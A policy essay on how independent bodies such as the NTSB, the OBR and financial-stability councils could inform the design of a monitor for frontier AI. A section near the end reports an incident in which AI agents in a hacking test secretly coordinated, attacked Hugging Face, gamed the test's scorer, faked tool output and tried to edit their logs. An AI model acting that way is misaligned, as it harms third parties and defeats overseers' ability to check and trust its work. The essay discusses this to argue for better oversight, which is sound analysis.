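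Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On this reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and punish them for refusing. The developer of a model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill.

Both descriptions give the powers to the government. AISI might carry out the tests, but a minister courting a company could choose not to order any. Making AISI independent would not solve this, because it would still have to ask the minister to use the powers. Parliament could instead let the monitor itself demand access to a model and go to court if the company refused.

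If the clause works through critical suppliers, it might also apply too late. An unreleased model does not yet supply an energy company, so AISI could still need the developer's voluntary cooperation to test it before deployment. In November, several weeks after ministers had tabled the clause, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British law.

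Smith's main objection is that Britain depends on foreign models and might get them later, or not at all, if it makes demands of their developers. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. This is a real drawback, especially if hospitals need the newest model to find flaws in their own computers. But Britain had no law compelling access at the time, so the figures do not show how much such a law would add to the 7%.

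Britain also has less leverage than the EU or the United States. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested making access to models a condition of selling in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. A company would probably accept a few weeks of testing to keep those customers, but it might refuse if the British tests delayed its launch everywhere or if the White House told it to refuse.

### Publishing bad news about a company that can say no

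A company that gives a monitor voluntary access to its models can influence the monitor without making a threat. Suppose the company fixes three serious faults each time the monitor tests an unreleased model. In the latest model, it refuses to fix one more fault, and the monitor's director is considering a public warning. The director thinks there is a 30% chance that the company would respond by withholding its next four models.

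Publishing protects users from one fault, but a 30% chance of losing access to four models with three faults each means that, on average, 3.6 other faults go unfixed. If all the faults are equally bad, a director who cares only about safety will keep quiet unless the chance of losing access is below about 8%. Fixed terms and a protected budget would not change that calculation, but a legal right of access to the models would, because the company could no longer retaliate by withholding them.

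There is little direct evidence that companies punish testers in this way. Retaliation cannot explain why developers were failing to keep their promises in May 2024, because AISI had not yet published a test of any named new model. In September 2026 the pressure came from the White House. AISI has also published several unflattering results without a developer publicly cutting it off. However, it found safety gaps in every leading model, which is less embarrassing for any one company than a report that only its model had failed. Outsiders would also be unlikely to learn about a warning that a director withheld for fear of retaliation.

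Voluntary access can also make the monitor's overall picture too favourable. Careless companies have more reason than careful ones to refuse testing, so good results might be weak evidence about the models nobody tested. Publishing a list of companies that refused would help. It would probably work best on companies that sell to hospitals and banks, because those customers might ask why a supplier refused.

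Companies can satisfy a promise of access without providing much of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported that in 2024 AISI mostly sent questions to models through a programming interface and could not examine the training data. The institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the version the public uses behaves differently from the one testers saw. A law on access would therefore need to cover the version for sale, a version with its safeguards switched off, and major updates after launch. It should also guarantee enough time for testing.

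Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on privileged access and do more to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that test AI systems for customers. AISI could help them share its testing software and set requirements for government contracts. This would give AISI useful work during another dispute with Washington. But the government hopes the industry will be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, so AISI would help promote companies whose tests it might later need to criticise.

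### Can a monitor with secrets be independent?

People who want to keep monitors in government can argue that the need for secrecy rules out real independence, because the government controls the secrets.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that, in the American system, the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, though government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on AI companies for money.

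This proposal shows that people outside a department can do secret tests. The centres would not be fully independent, though, because they rely on contracts with the Defense Department. They would probably find it easier to tell an AI company that its model was dangerous than to tell the Pentagon that its threshold was wrong.

Security clearances give a government stronger control over a monitor than funding does. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a federal employment board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying a worker a security clearance, and American courts have since been reluctant to question such decisions. A president who could not dismiss a monitor's director might revoke the director's clearance instead. The director would keep the job and the salary but lose access to the most important evidence. Congress could require written reasons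 and immediate notice to its intelligence committees, though it might struggle to force the president to restore the clearance.

Cleared legislators can receive findings that the public cannot see, but only if nobody can block those findings from reaching them. In August 2019 an American intelligence official filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Michael Atkinson, judged it urgent and credible. The law required the acting intelligence director to send it to Congress within seven days, but he withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. Atkinson then told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed, without revealing its contents, and public pressure forced its release within weeks. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

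Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee had a similar problem with timing. Its members, who come from both houses of Parliament, see classified material, but the prime minister can require them to remove sensitive passages before publication. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019. Johnson did not clear it before the December election, and it was not published until July 2020.

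Besides having cleared staff and a secure room, an AI monitor should therefore be able to send a secret finding directly to a cross-party committee without first asking a minister. The law could also require it to announce publicly that it had sent one, as Atkinson in effect did, even if the details had to stay secret. If the model was already on sale, the announcement could not name it until the developer had fixed the fault, because otherwise attackers would know where to look.

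## Bodies that investigate and publish but cannot give orders

A legislative committee or a minister can read a secret warning and do nothing about it. Some legislatures have tried to make that harder while still leaving the decision to politicians. They give an expert body access to information and a duty to publish, and they expect whoever receives its advice to respond publicly. This is a comply-or-explain duty, and financial regulators use similar ones.

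The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, works roughly like this. So do Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the public finances, and its Climate Change Committee, which advises on cutting emissions.

| Body | Access to information | What it publishes | Who has to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Can subpoena records and witnesses | The probable cause of each accident, with recommendations | The transportation secretary, within 90 days |
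| OBR | Legal right to government information it reasonably needs | At least two forecasts a year | The government, if it rejects a forecast |
| Climate Change Committee | No power to compel anybody | A progress report by 30 June each year | The government, by 15 October |

The climate committee can manage without the power to demand evidence because it can estimate a country's emissions from fuel sales and other statistics. An AI monitor could not learn much about an unreleased model that way.

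### Why accident investigators left the transport department

Congress first assigned air accident investigations to the Commerce Department, in 1926. The job passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940 and, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, to the new NTSB in 1967. Congress put the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA approves aircraft designs and runs air traffic control, and the encyclopedia entry *National Transportation Safety Board* explains that the investigators often ended up investigating it.

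In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and the pilots barely landed the plane. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require a safer lock and vents in the cabin floor. The FAA instead let the manufacturer fix the doors voluntarily. In March 1974 the same type of door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

Congress passed a law separating the board from the department at the end of that year. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* identifies unbiased investigation as the benefit of separation. But the board had made the right recommendation about the DC-10 while it was still part of the department. Separation made it easier for the board to criticise the FAA, but the FAA still did not have to follow its recommendations.

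#### How an inquiry runs

The NTSB sends a team to a major crash within hours. Its staff of only about 400 cannot know every aircraft in detail, so it invites the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to contribute engineers. These parties may not send lawyers or insurers. The board usually publishes a preliminary report after about a month, later releases the evidence, and votes on the probable cause at a public meeting, often more than a year after the accident.

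Using a company's engineers to investigate that company's aircraft risks bias. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* reported that some experts wanted the board to rely more on government laboratories and universities to reduce that risk.

Federal law bars people suing for damages from using the board's report as evidence. If the report could decide who paid, companies would contest its wording and their employees would tell investigators less. The board also aims to prevent future accidents, not to determine legal fault. Bereaved families can still use much of the factual evidence that investigators collect, and can hire experts to interpret it.

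#### How many recommendations people follow

The NTSB has made more than 15,000 recommendations and counts over 80% of them as adopted. That is a high rate for a body that cannot give orders, but the board does its own grading, and a new line in a manual counts as much as a new safety system on every train. The figure also doesn't measure how long adoption took. In 1970 the board recommended automatic controls to stop trains from colliding. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

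After an army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB (2026) issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The board graded 11 of the FAA's 33 replies "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026). It uses that grade when an agency disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long.

The main dispute concerned a system that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said it could have alerted the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision. The FAA's head had told Reuters that the agency could act without Congress but preferred direction from lawmakers. The Senate had unanimously passed one bill, which fell one vote short in the House, and the House had passed a rival bill by 396 votes to 10. The public knew who had refused and why, and large majorities in both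 chambers wanted action, but neither bill was law more than nineteen months after the crash.

### Firing a member and closing a board

President Trump fired Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice-chair, in May 2025. Brown immediately lost access to his office, equipment and staff, according to Democracy Forward. The president's nominees serve five-year terms on the five-member board, according to CBS News' *Trump White House fires Biden-appointed vice chair of NTSB*, and Brown's term was due to end on 31 December 2026. His replacement, John DeLeeuw, is a pilot and American Airlines executive.

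Brown also argues that the dismissal was racially discriminatory. The administration denies this and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Black Board Members Push for Constitutional Accountability* (2026), also told the courts they could not second-guess such a firing for any reason. Brown's term is nearly over, so a victory could bring back pay but little time in the job.

The board rejected the 11 replies from Trump's own FAA after he had fired both Brown and Todd Inman. This is fairly good evidence that the dismissals had not silenced the board, though they may have had effects that outsiders would not see, such as a member choosing not to press a point.

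The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates explosions and leaks at chemical plants, has no regulatory powers and costs about $14 million a year. In 2025 the White House proposed closing it and wanted its funding "permanently canceled" by the end of September 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review. The board's own budget request then asked for zero dollars, as an agency may have to do when its request goes through the president.

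Congress refused to close the Chemical Safety Board and in January 2026 approved about $14 million for it, according to NSPE, an engineers' society. The president proposed closure again for fiscal year 2027, according to the board's *Budget Request FY 2027*. OPB (2026), an Oregon broadcaster, called this the sixth attempt since 2017 and reported that Republicans in Congress wanted to keep the board but cut its funding by more than 40%. The administration told OPB that it considered the board unconstitutional.

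Congress has so far treated the Chemical Safety Board better than it treated the Office of Technology Assessment, which was also small and powerless. One likely reason is that people in places where accidents happen defend the board. When OPB wrote its story, the board was investigating a chemical disaster in Longview, Washington, and the local member of Congress sat on the committee that would discuss the board's funding. An AI monitor that helped prevent disasters would not have this kind of local support.

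### Budget forecasts that flatter the government

An accident investigator explains harm that has already happened, whereas a body testing an unreleased model has to judge what might happen. This judgment is closer to budget forecasting, which finance ministries have often done badly.

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. On average, governments expected healthier budgets than they got. The chart in *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts* (de Rugy) gives Frankel's estimates of the gap as 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. In an economy of £3 trillion, the last figure is £45 billion a year.

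The bias was larger during booms, which ministries assumed would last, and in eurozone countries, which had promised to keep their deficits below a fixed limit. A ministry that expected to miss the limit could forecast faster growth instead of raising taxes. A law that banned AI models above some score for dangerous ability might tempt a government-housed tester in the same way, because its minister would have a reason to want scores just below the limit.

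Chile tried to remove the temptation to make overoptimistic budget forecasts. Since 2000 it has aimed to balance its budget as it would look in a normal year, which depends on how fast the economy can grow and the price of copper, its main export. Frankel (2011), in *A Solution to Overoptimistic Forecasts and Fiscal Procyclicality*, explains that panels of outside experts estimate trend output and the ten-year copper price, while politicians still decide taxes and spending. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic even in booms, and that the country saved money between 2002 and 2007 that it could spend in the following recession.

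Chile is only one country, though, and it was lucky that the copper price nearly quadrupled between 2003 and 2006, which would have made almost any forecaster look cautious. The stronger lesson comes from the design of its system, which let experts decide only the assumptions that politicians were most tempted to distort.

#### The Office for Budget Responsibility

Britain went further in 2010 by giving the whole forecast to a new body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Until then the Treasury had made the forecast, and the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, had made the final decisions on it. A 2011 act requires the OBR to examine whether the public finances are sustainable, and to work objectively, transparently and impartially. The act gives the OBR complete discretion over how it does this.

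The act also bars the OBR from considering the effects of alternative policies. It can tell the public what the Chancellor's Budget will cost but not what the opposition's would have cost. This keeps it out of many political fights. A law for an AI monitor could similarly require the monitor to report what a model can do, and how sure the monitor is, while barring it from recommending for or against release.

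The Chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the chair and the two other senior forecasters of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Under a charter that Parliament approves, the government normally adopts the OBR's forecast as its own, and must tell Parliament why if it disagrees.

In September 2022 the UK government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without asking the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) for a forecast, although the OBR had offered to produce one. Investors, alarmed partly by the missing forecast, sold British government bonds so fast that the Bank of England had to step in, and the Chancellor lost his job within weeks. In 2024 Parliament passed an act that lets the OBR publish an assessment on its own initiative if a government announces very large measures without one.

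An AI monitor would need the same right to start work without being asked. It should not expect the same help from markets, because a government that borrows every week sees its lenders react immediately, while a hospital that buys an untested model may not notice a problem for years.

Independence has not made the OBR a very accurate forecaster. For much of its existence, it predicted a recovery in productivity growth that did not come, even though no minister pressured it to be optimistic.

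#### The chair who resigned

On 26 November 2025 the OBR accidentally made its forecast available online before Chancellor Rachel Reeves began her Budget speech. Its chair, Richard Hughes, apologised the same day. *Letter from Richard Hughes to Dame Meg Hillier MP* (Hughes, 2025) told the head of the Treasury Committee that Baroness Hogg, who chaired the OBR's oversight board, would supervise an investigation.

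The investigation reported on 1 December, and Hughes resigned that day. The investigation called the release the "worst failure" in the office's 15 years, according to PoliticsHome's *Richard Hughes Resigns As OBR Chair Over Budget Leak*. City AM's *OBR chair Richard Hughes resigns after leak ‘inflicted heavy damage’ on watchdog* reported that the investigation found weaknesses in how the office protected confidential documents, and that the government had put pressure on Hughes.

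Hughes resigned, so the committee's veto over dismissal did not matter. Three days earlier, he had published a letter setting out what the OBR had told the Treasury before the Budget, and opponents used it to accuse Reeves of exaggerating the shortfall in the public finances. The leak was a serious security failure that might have ended any chair's career, but it also gave an annoyed government a respectable reason to want him gone.

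An AI monitor would hold more dangerous secrets than those in a Budget. Private testers already attract thieves. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A statutory monitor that suffered a worse theft could lose both its director and the companies' cooperation.

### The climate committee and the advice ministers like

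Parliament created the Climate Change Committee in the Climate Change Act 2008. The committee recommends a level for each "carbon budget", a legal limit on Britain's emissions over five years. Ministers set each budget about twelve years ahead, and they must publish their reasons if they choose a different level.

Governments of both main parties set the first six budgets in line with the committee's advice. In 2019 it recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, and Parliament made that target law within two months. Ministers have been much slower to adopt the policies needed to meet it. In July 2024 the committee found that credible plans covered only a third of the cuts required for Britain's 2030 target.

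The difference is unsurprising because ministers will probably have left office before a limit for the 2030s takes effect, but will face voters' reactions to changes in home heating at the next election. Governments might likewise accept an AI monitor's general standards readily but resist its advice to delay a particular launch that is days away.

The written reply has more force when a court can use it. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets did not satisfy the act. Campaigners could bring those cases because the act also requires ministers to meet the budgets. If ministers only had to answer a monitor's warning, judges would have much less to enforce.

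Ministers can also weaken such a committee by neglect. This one had only an interim chair for about two years after its chair's term ended in 2023. Losing political support is a larger threat. Hardly any MPs voted against the act in 2008, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it, arguing that its targets made energy more expensive. The committee's long record of good relations with both parties did not prevent this, because the dispute was over the goal Parliament had given it.

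### A warning that cannot wait 90 days

These bodies work slowly, but AI incidents can develop within hours. In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary that an agent set up a secret message board on 8 July, and that agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours. When one of them later found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours.

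An outside body that learns of such an attack from a company's report cannot stop it in time, but could still warn other companies running similar agents. Accident investigators can give such warnings by issuing urgent recommendations before they finish an investigation. In March 2025, six weeks after the Washington collision and ten months before its final report, the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation to keep helicopters off a stretch of route near the airport while planes were using certain runways. The FAA imposed the restriction within days.

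An AI law could give a minister perhaps 48 hours for a first answer to an urgent warning and 90 days for a full one. The first answer would often be "we don't know yet", which is acceptable if it comes with a decision about what to do meanwhile. But the FAA could act quickly because it already had the power to close a route. If no minister can pause a model, a fast public reply may only show that the government is helpless. The Kill Switch Act, a US bill from summer 2026, would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

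Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the gravest, according to PYMNTS. Seven days is too long to wait for a report of an attack like July's. The bill would also send the reports to a department that promotes the AI industry, though the duty to inform Congress would limit its ability to withhold the gravest ones.

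### Who investigates when AI agents attack somebody

After the attack, a coalition of AI policy groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). IAPP reported that Senator Josh Hawley planned a Senate inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 questions. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts.

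Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their proposal for a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. The investigator could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts. To protect companies, it would open an inquiry only when an incident met clear criteria, limit the inquiry to that incident, and keep certain information confidential.

The NTSB's history with the FAA is another reason to keep Arnold and Llerena's investigator separate from testers such as AISI, whose tests it might have to examine. However, the investigator would probably not be protected from an American president, because the Supreme Court called investigation an executive power in *Slaughter*.

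#### METR's six days at OpenAI

According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that a good private inquiry would need companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. The main questions would be what drove an AI system to misbehave and how its training had produced that motive.

The inquiry that OpenAI allowed in August was narrower. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at the company, according to beSpacific, which reproduced the opening of their report. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all covering 7 to 13 July, which included the agents' private reasoning. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the company's plans for preventing another. It also excluded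 similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, so the investigators could not trace where the behaviour came from.

They still found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked output from the agents' tools, although the fakes were crude trials. Arnold and Llerena described agents that hid their behaviour from OpenAI's staff, but Greenblatt's more careful summary was that the agents were mostly trying to deceive the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A company engineer deciding how to prevent a repeat would need to know the difference, and OpenAI's outside critics would probably not have learned it from a press release.

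METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the unreleased model behind most of the attack, so the investigators could not question it. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to read the transcripts. A version of GPT-5.6 had taken a small part in the attack, and one of the model's summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. The NTSB also borrows expertise from the companies it investigates, but it can demand evidence they would prefer to withhold.

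OpenAI could remove material from the report before publication. METR said that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own findings the same day, and that the outside investigators had not seen them beforehand or checked them.

METR has more money than many public investigators. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about five times the Chemical Safety Board's annual budget. It could afford a longer inquiry, but it could not make OpenAI agree to one. A statutory investigator could have ordered the company to preserve the model in a usable form, much as an airline must preserve wreckage, and could have followed the evidence back to May. That investigator would also have needed reliable records. Some of the agents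 tried to edit the logs of their actions, and failed only because the transcripts came from logs they could not reach.

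## Councils that watch for risk across the financial system

An accident investigator starts from one event, usually at one company, but other dangers come from the way many companies depend on each other and can grow for years without an incident to investigate. Before 2008 the insurer AIG sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. Each bank thought it had reduced its risk, but if AIG could not pay, they would all lose money at once. No regulator had the job of adding up what AIG had promised. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve had to lend the company $85 billion.

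The United States, the European Union and Britain each responded to the crisis by creating a body to look for dangers of this kind. The three bodies differ in how independent they are of elected politicians.

| Body | Who chairs it | Strongest power | What others must do with its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Oversight Council (US, 2010) | The Treasury Secretary | Puts a company under Federal Reserve supervision | Regulators adopt a formal recommendation within 90 days or explain why not |
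| European Systemic Risk Board (EU, 2011) | The president of the European Central Bank | None beyond warnings and recommendations | Recipients act or explain |
| Financial Policy Committee (UK, 2013) | The governor of the Bank of England | Sets a capital buffer for banks and gives orders to regulators | Regulators comply or explain |

### The American council and the Treasury Secretary's veto

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) brings together the heads of the American financial regulators. Its main power is to designate a company that is not a bank, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) explains that the law allows this only if the company's failure or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. At least two-thirds of the voting members,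 including the Treasury Secretary, must also agree.

So the secretary cannot designate a company alone but can block any designation. Since the *Slaughter* ruling, the president can probably also dismiss most of the other voting members, the main exception being the Federal Reserve's chair.

#### The MetLife case

By the end of 2014 the council had designated four companies, the last being the life insurer MetLife. The council feared that if MetLife failed, its trading partners would suffer losses, and the company might have to sell so many assets at once that prices fell across the market. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled the designation. She found that the council had promised in its 2012 guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but with MetLife had assumed the distress and asked only what would follow. It had also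 refused to consider what supervision would cost the company. The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on the case.

Collyer's objections are reasonable, since a council that ignored both likelihood and cost could put almost any large company under supervision. But her approach is hard to apply to rare disasters. Suppose an insurer has a 1 in 500 chance of collapsing each year, a collapse would cost the country $500 billion, and supervision would halve the chance. Supervision is then worth $500 million a year, so it fails a cost-benefit test if it costs $600 million. If the chance is really 1 in 250, supervision is worth $1 billion and passes easily. The company's record would not be enough to determine which figure was right, because even the riskier company would have a 96% chance of surviving ten years, so whoever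 chose the estimate would largely decide whether to supervise the company.

#### Three sets of rules in seven years

The council has changed its approach with each change of party in the White House. Under its 2019 guidance, from Trump's first term, it was to look first at risky activities across the whole market and designate individual companies only in rare cases, after a cost-benefit analysis. In 2023, under Biden, it dropped these restrictions. The council was not persuaded that the MetLife ruling required it to weigh costs or the likelihood of distress, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023). In March 2026, under Bessent, the council voted unanimously to propose restoring the restrictions. It was still working on the final text in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026).

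There is a good argument for starting with activities. If only one company comes under stricter rules, a risky practice can move to its competitors, and the specialised regulators usually know more about the practice than the council does. But a company may fall between regulators, as AIG did. Public Citizen and two other campaign groups objected in *Comment to FSOC* (2026) that the proposal would make it harder to designate companies that endanger the financial system.

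The 2026 draft would also go further than the 2019 guidance by having the council consider whether regulation places "undue burdens" on the economy. Its reasoning is that slow growth can threaten financial stability, and slow growth does make it harder for people to repay their loans. But a monitor with this mandate can treat a safety rule as a danger. Trump's order similarly told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to weigh the economic benefits of reactors.

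The council would also be more useful as a monitor if it could write to a regulator about a risk and request a written answer by a set date, saying what the regulator proposed to do. This would be weaker than the council's existing power to make formal recommendations, but the council might use it more often if it finds those too confrontational.

The changes in guidance may have mattered less than one would expect from the arguments about them. According to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, the council has designated no company in more than a decade, a period that includes all of Biden's term. The power could still influence companies that want to avoid designation. General Electric sold most of its lending business after the council designated it, and the council removed the designation from what remained in 2016. But a company has little reason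 to make such sales if it expects no administration to use the power.

#### The research office

Congress also created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) inside the Treasury to collect data and study risks for the council. The office can require financial companies to hand over data, including data on "repo," short-term loans backed by securities that hedge funds and banks use to borrow enormous sums. Regulators could already see about $7 trillion of these loans. The OFR's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* describes a new data collection that made another $5 trillion visible.

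Large financial companies fund the office through fees, so it doesn't need Congress to approve its funding each year, but that has not protected it from cuts by the Treasury. In 2018 the first Trump administration laid off 40 of its staff and planned to cut its budget by a quarter, according to Competition Policy International's *Trump administration shrinks finance watchdog*, which cites Reuters. The office grew again under Biden and then shrank faster than before.

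| Fiscal year | Spending | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $70.5 million | 111 |
| 2024 | $119.1 million | 162 |
| 2025 | $100.5 million | 189 |
| 2026 (estimate) | $85.5 million | 72 |
| 2027 (estimate) | $62.0 million | 72 |

The staff figure for 2025 is an average over the year, so it does not show how many people left. The office had 205 employees in January 2025 and 109 at the end of September, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. The fall in spending planned for 2027, by contrast, looks worse than it is, because nearly all of it comes from one-off costs ending, such as severance pay.

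Republicans in Congress tried to eliminate the office in 2025, arguing that it duplicated other agencies' work and that the council could do its own research. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision could not go into their budget bill. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reports that the Treasury then reduced the office's budget for 2026, and that managers gave this as the reason for further layoffs. An unnamed employee told the magazine that the administration did not want anybody pointing out risks, and the Treasury did not comment. One employee's account is weak evidence of a motive, but saving money is a poor explanation for the cuts, because banks pay for the office and taxpayers saved nothing.

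### The British committee and its yearly letter

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has twelve voting members. Six are senior Bank officials, five are outsiders appointed by the Chancellor, and one runs the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial companies treat their customers. A Treasury official attends but cannot vote (Bank of England, *Financial Stability Report*, 2025). The Treasury therefore hears about a danger while the committee is still discussing it, but cannot block the decision. An AI monitor could give ministers the same early knowledge by letting an official attend its meetings without a vote.

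The committee can order the bank regulators to use tools that Parliament has approved, such as limits on how much people may borrow against their homes. It cannot aim an order at a single named company. It can also make recommendations to anybody, and it can require the regulators to comply with these or explain why not. In 2014 it recommended that loans of 4.5 times the borrower's income or more make up no more than 15% of new mortgage lending.

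The committee also sets the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. Capital is money that belongs to a bank's owners and can absorb losses. At the current rate of 2%, a bank with £100 billion of British loans, adjusted for how risky they are, needs an extra £2 billion of capital. When the pandemic began in March 2020, the committee cut the rate from 1% to zero so that banks could keep lending.

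#### What the Chancellor may ask for

Elected politicians influence the committee mainly through a remit letter, which the law requires the government to send at least once a year. The letter describes the government's economic policy and makes recommendations. The committee must reply publicly and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. By law, it must put financial stability first and support the government's policy only where the two don't conflict.

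In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), sent on 28 October, Chancellor John Healey thanked the committee for its work on AI risks and urged it to finish loosening some rules on bank capital "as quickly as possible". He also wanted it to consider how its mortgage rules could help more people buy homes. This ministerial pressure was public, since Healey copied the letter to three parliamentary committees and anybody can read it. By contrast, the public learned about the order in Washington to pause CAISSI's reports from unnamed officials.

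A public letter does not show whether the pressure works. The Bank had proposed most of these changes in July, three months before Healey wrote, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026), so his letter did not start them. But Healey's predecessor had also stressed growth in the previous year's letter, and the committee's outside members know that a Chancellor decides whether to reappoint them.

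#### From a stress test to a lower requirement

Every two years, the committee checks whether the big banks could survive a bad recession. The Bank's staff invent one, with falling house prices and rising unemployment, and work out what it would do to each bank's loans. In the 2025 test, the banks' high-quality capital fell from 14.5% of their risk-adjusted assets to 11.0% in the first year, according to TechRound. That was still well above the minimum, so in December 2025 the committee decided not to ask any bank to strengthen its position.

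The committee also considered household and company debt, which was fairly low. It then lowered its benchmark for the banking system's capital needs, from 14% of risk-adjusted assets to 13%, and left the countercyclical buffer unchanged. City AM's *Bank of England warns of rising global threat* quotes the governor, Andrew Bailey, calling the decision a "sensible reflection of conditions". The industry's trade body had complained that the rules made banks hold up to £54 billion too much capital.

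This was the first cut in British banks' capital requirements since the 2008 crisis, and the same report warned that threats to the financial system had grown during the year. The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending* lists the stretched share prices of companies investing in AI among those threats. The two judgements can be consistent, because banks may be strong enough to cope with the greater threats. However, the test only shows that they could cope with the hypothetical recession the staff designed. Someone had to choose how severe to make that recession, and a harsher one would have produced a lower figure.

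The committee could also use the invented recession as a comparison for real events. In March 2026, when energy prices and markets were in turmoil, conditions had not become as severe as in the scenario, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

The committee repeated its December 2025 pattern a year later. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reported that the committee would keep the 13% benchmark and planned to loosen other capital rules, while warning that several risks could hit at once. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, alone or in groups. Officials who were only following the government's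 wishes would probably not have published those warnings alongside a plan the government wanted.

Two months earlier, the American council's staff had told it that the financial system was resilient and "poised to support economic growth", according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026). The two countries face different risks, and the American statement is a short summary of a private meeting, in which staff may have been much gloomier. The public cannot tell whether they were, because the council mostly publishes summaries between its annual reports, whereas the British committee publishes a long argument for its view.

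### The European board that can only warn

The European Systemic Risk Board can send a warning about a danger, or a recommendation about what to do, to a government, a regulator or the European Union itself, but it cannot change rules. Recipients of a recommendation must "act or explain", which means reporting what they have done or justifying doing nothing. If the board finds the justification inadequate, it tells the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council, where national ministers meet.

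The board can keep its warnings secret. To publish one, it needs two-thirds of the votes and must tell the ministers in the Council beforehand so that they can prepare a response. Most of the voters are governors of national central banks, who may hesitate to embarrass a colleague who might later vote on a warning about their own country.

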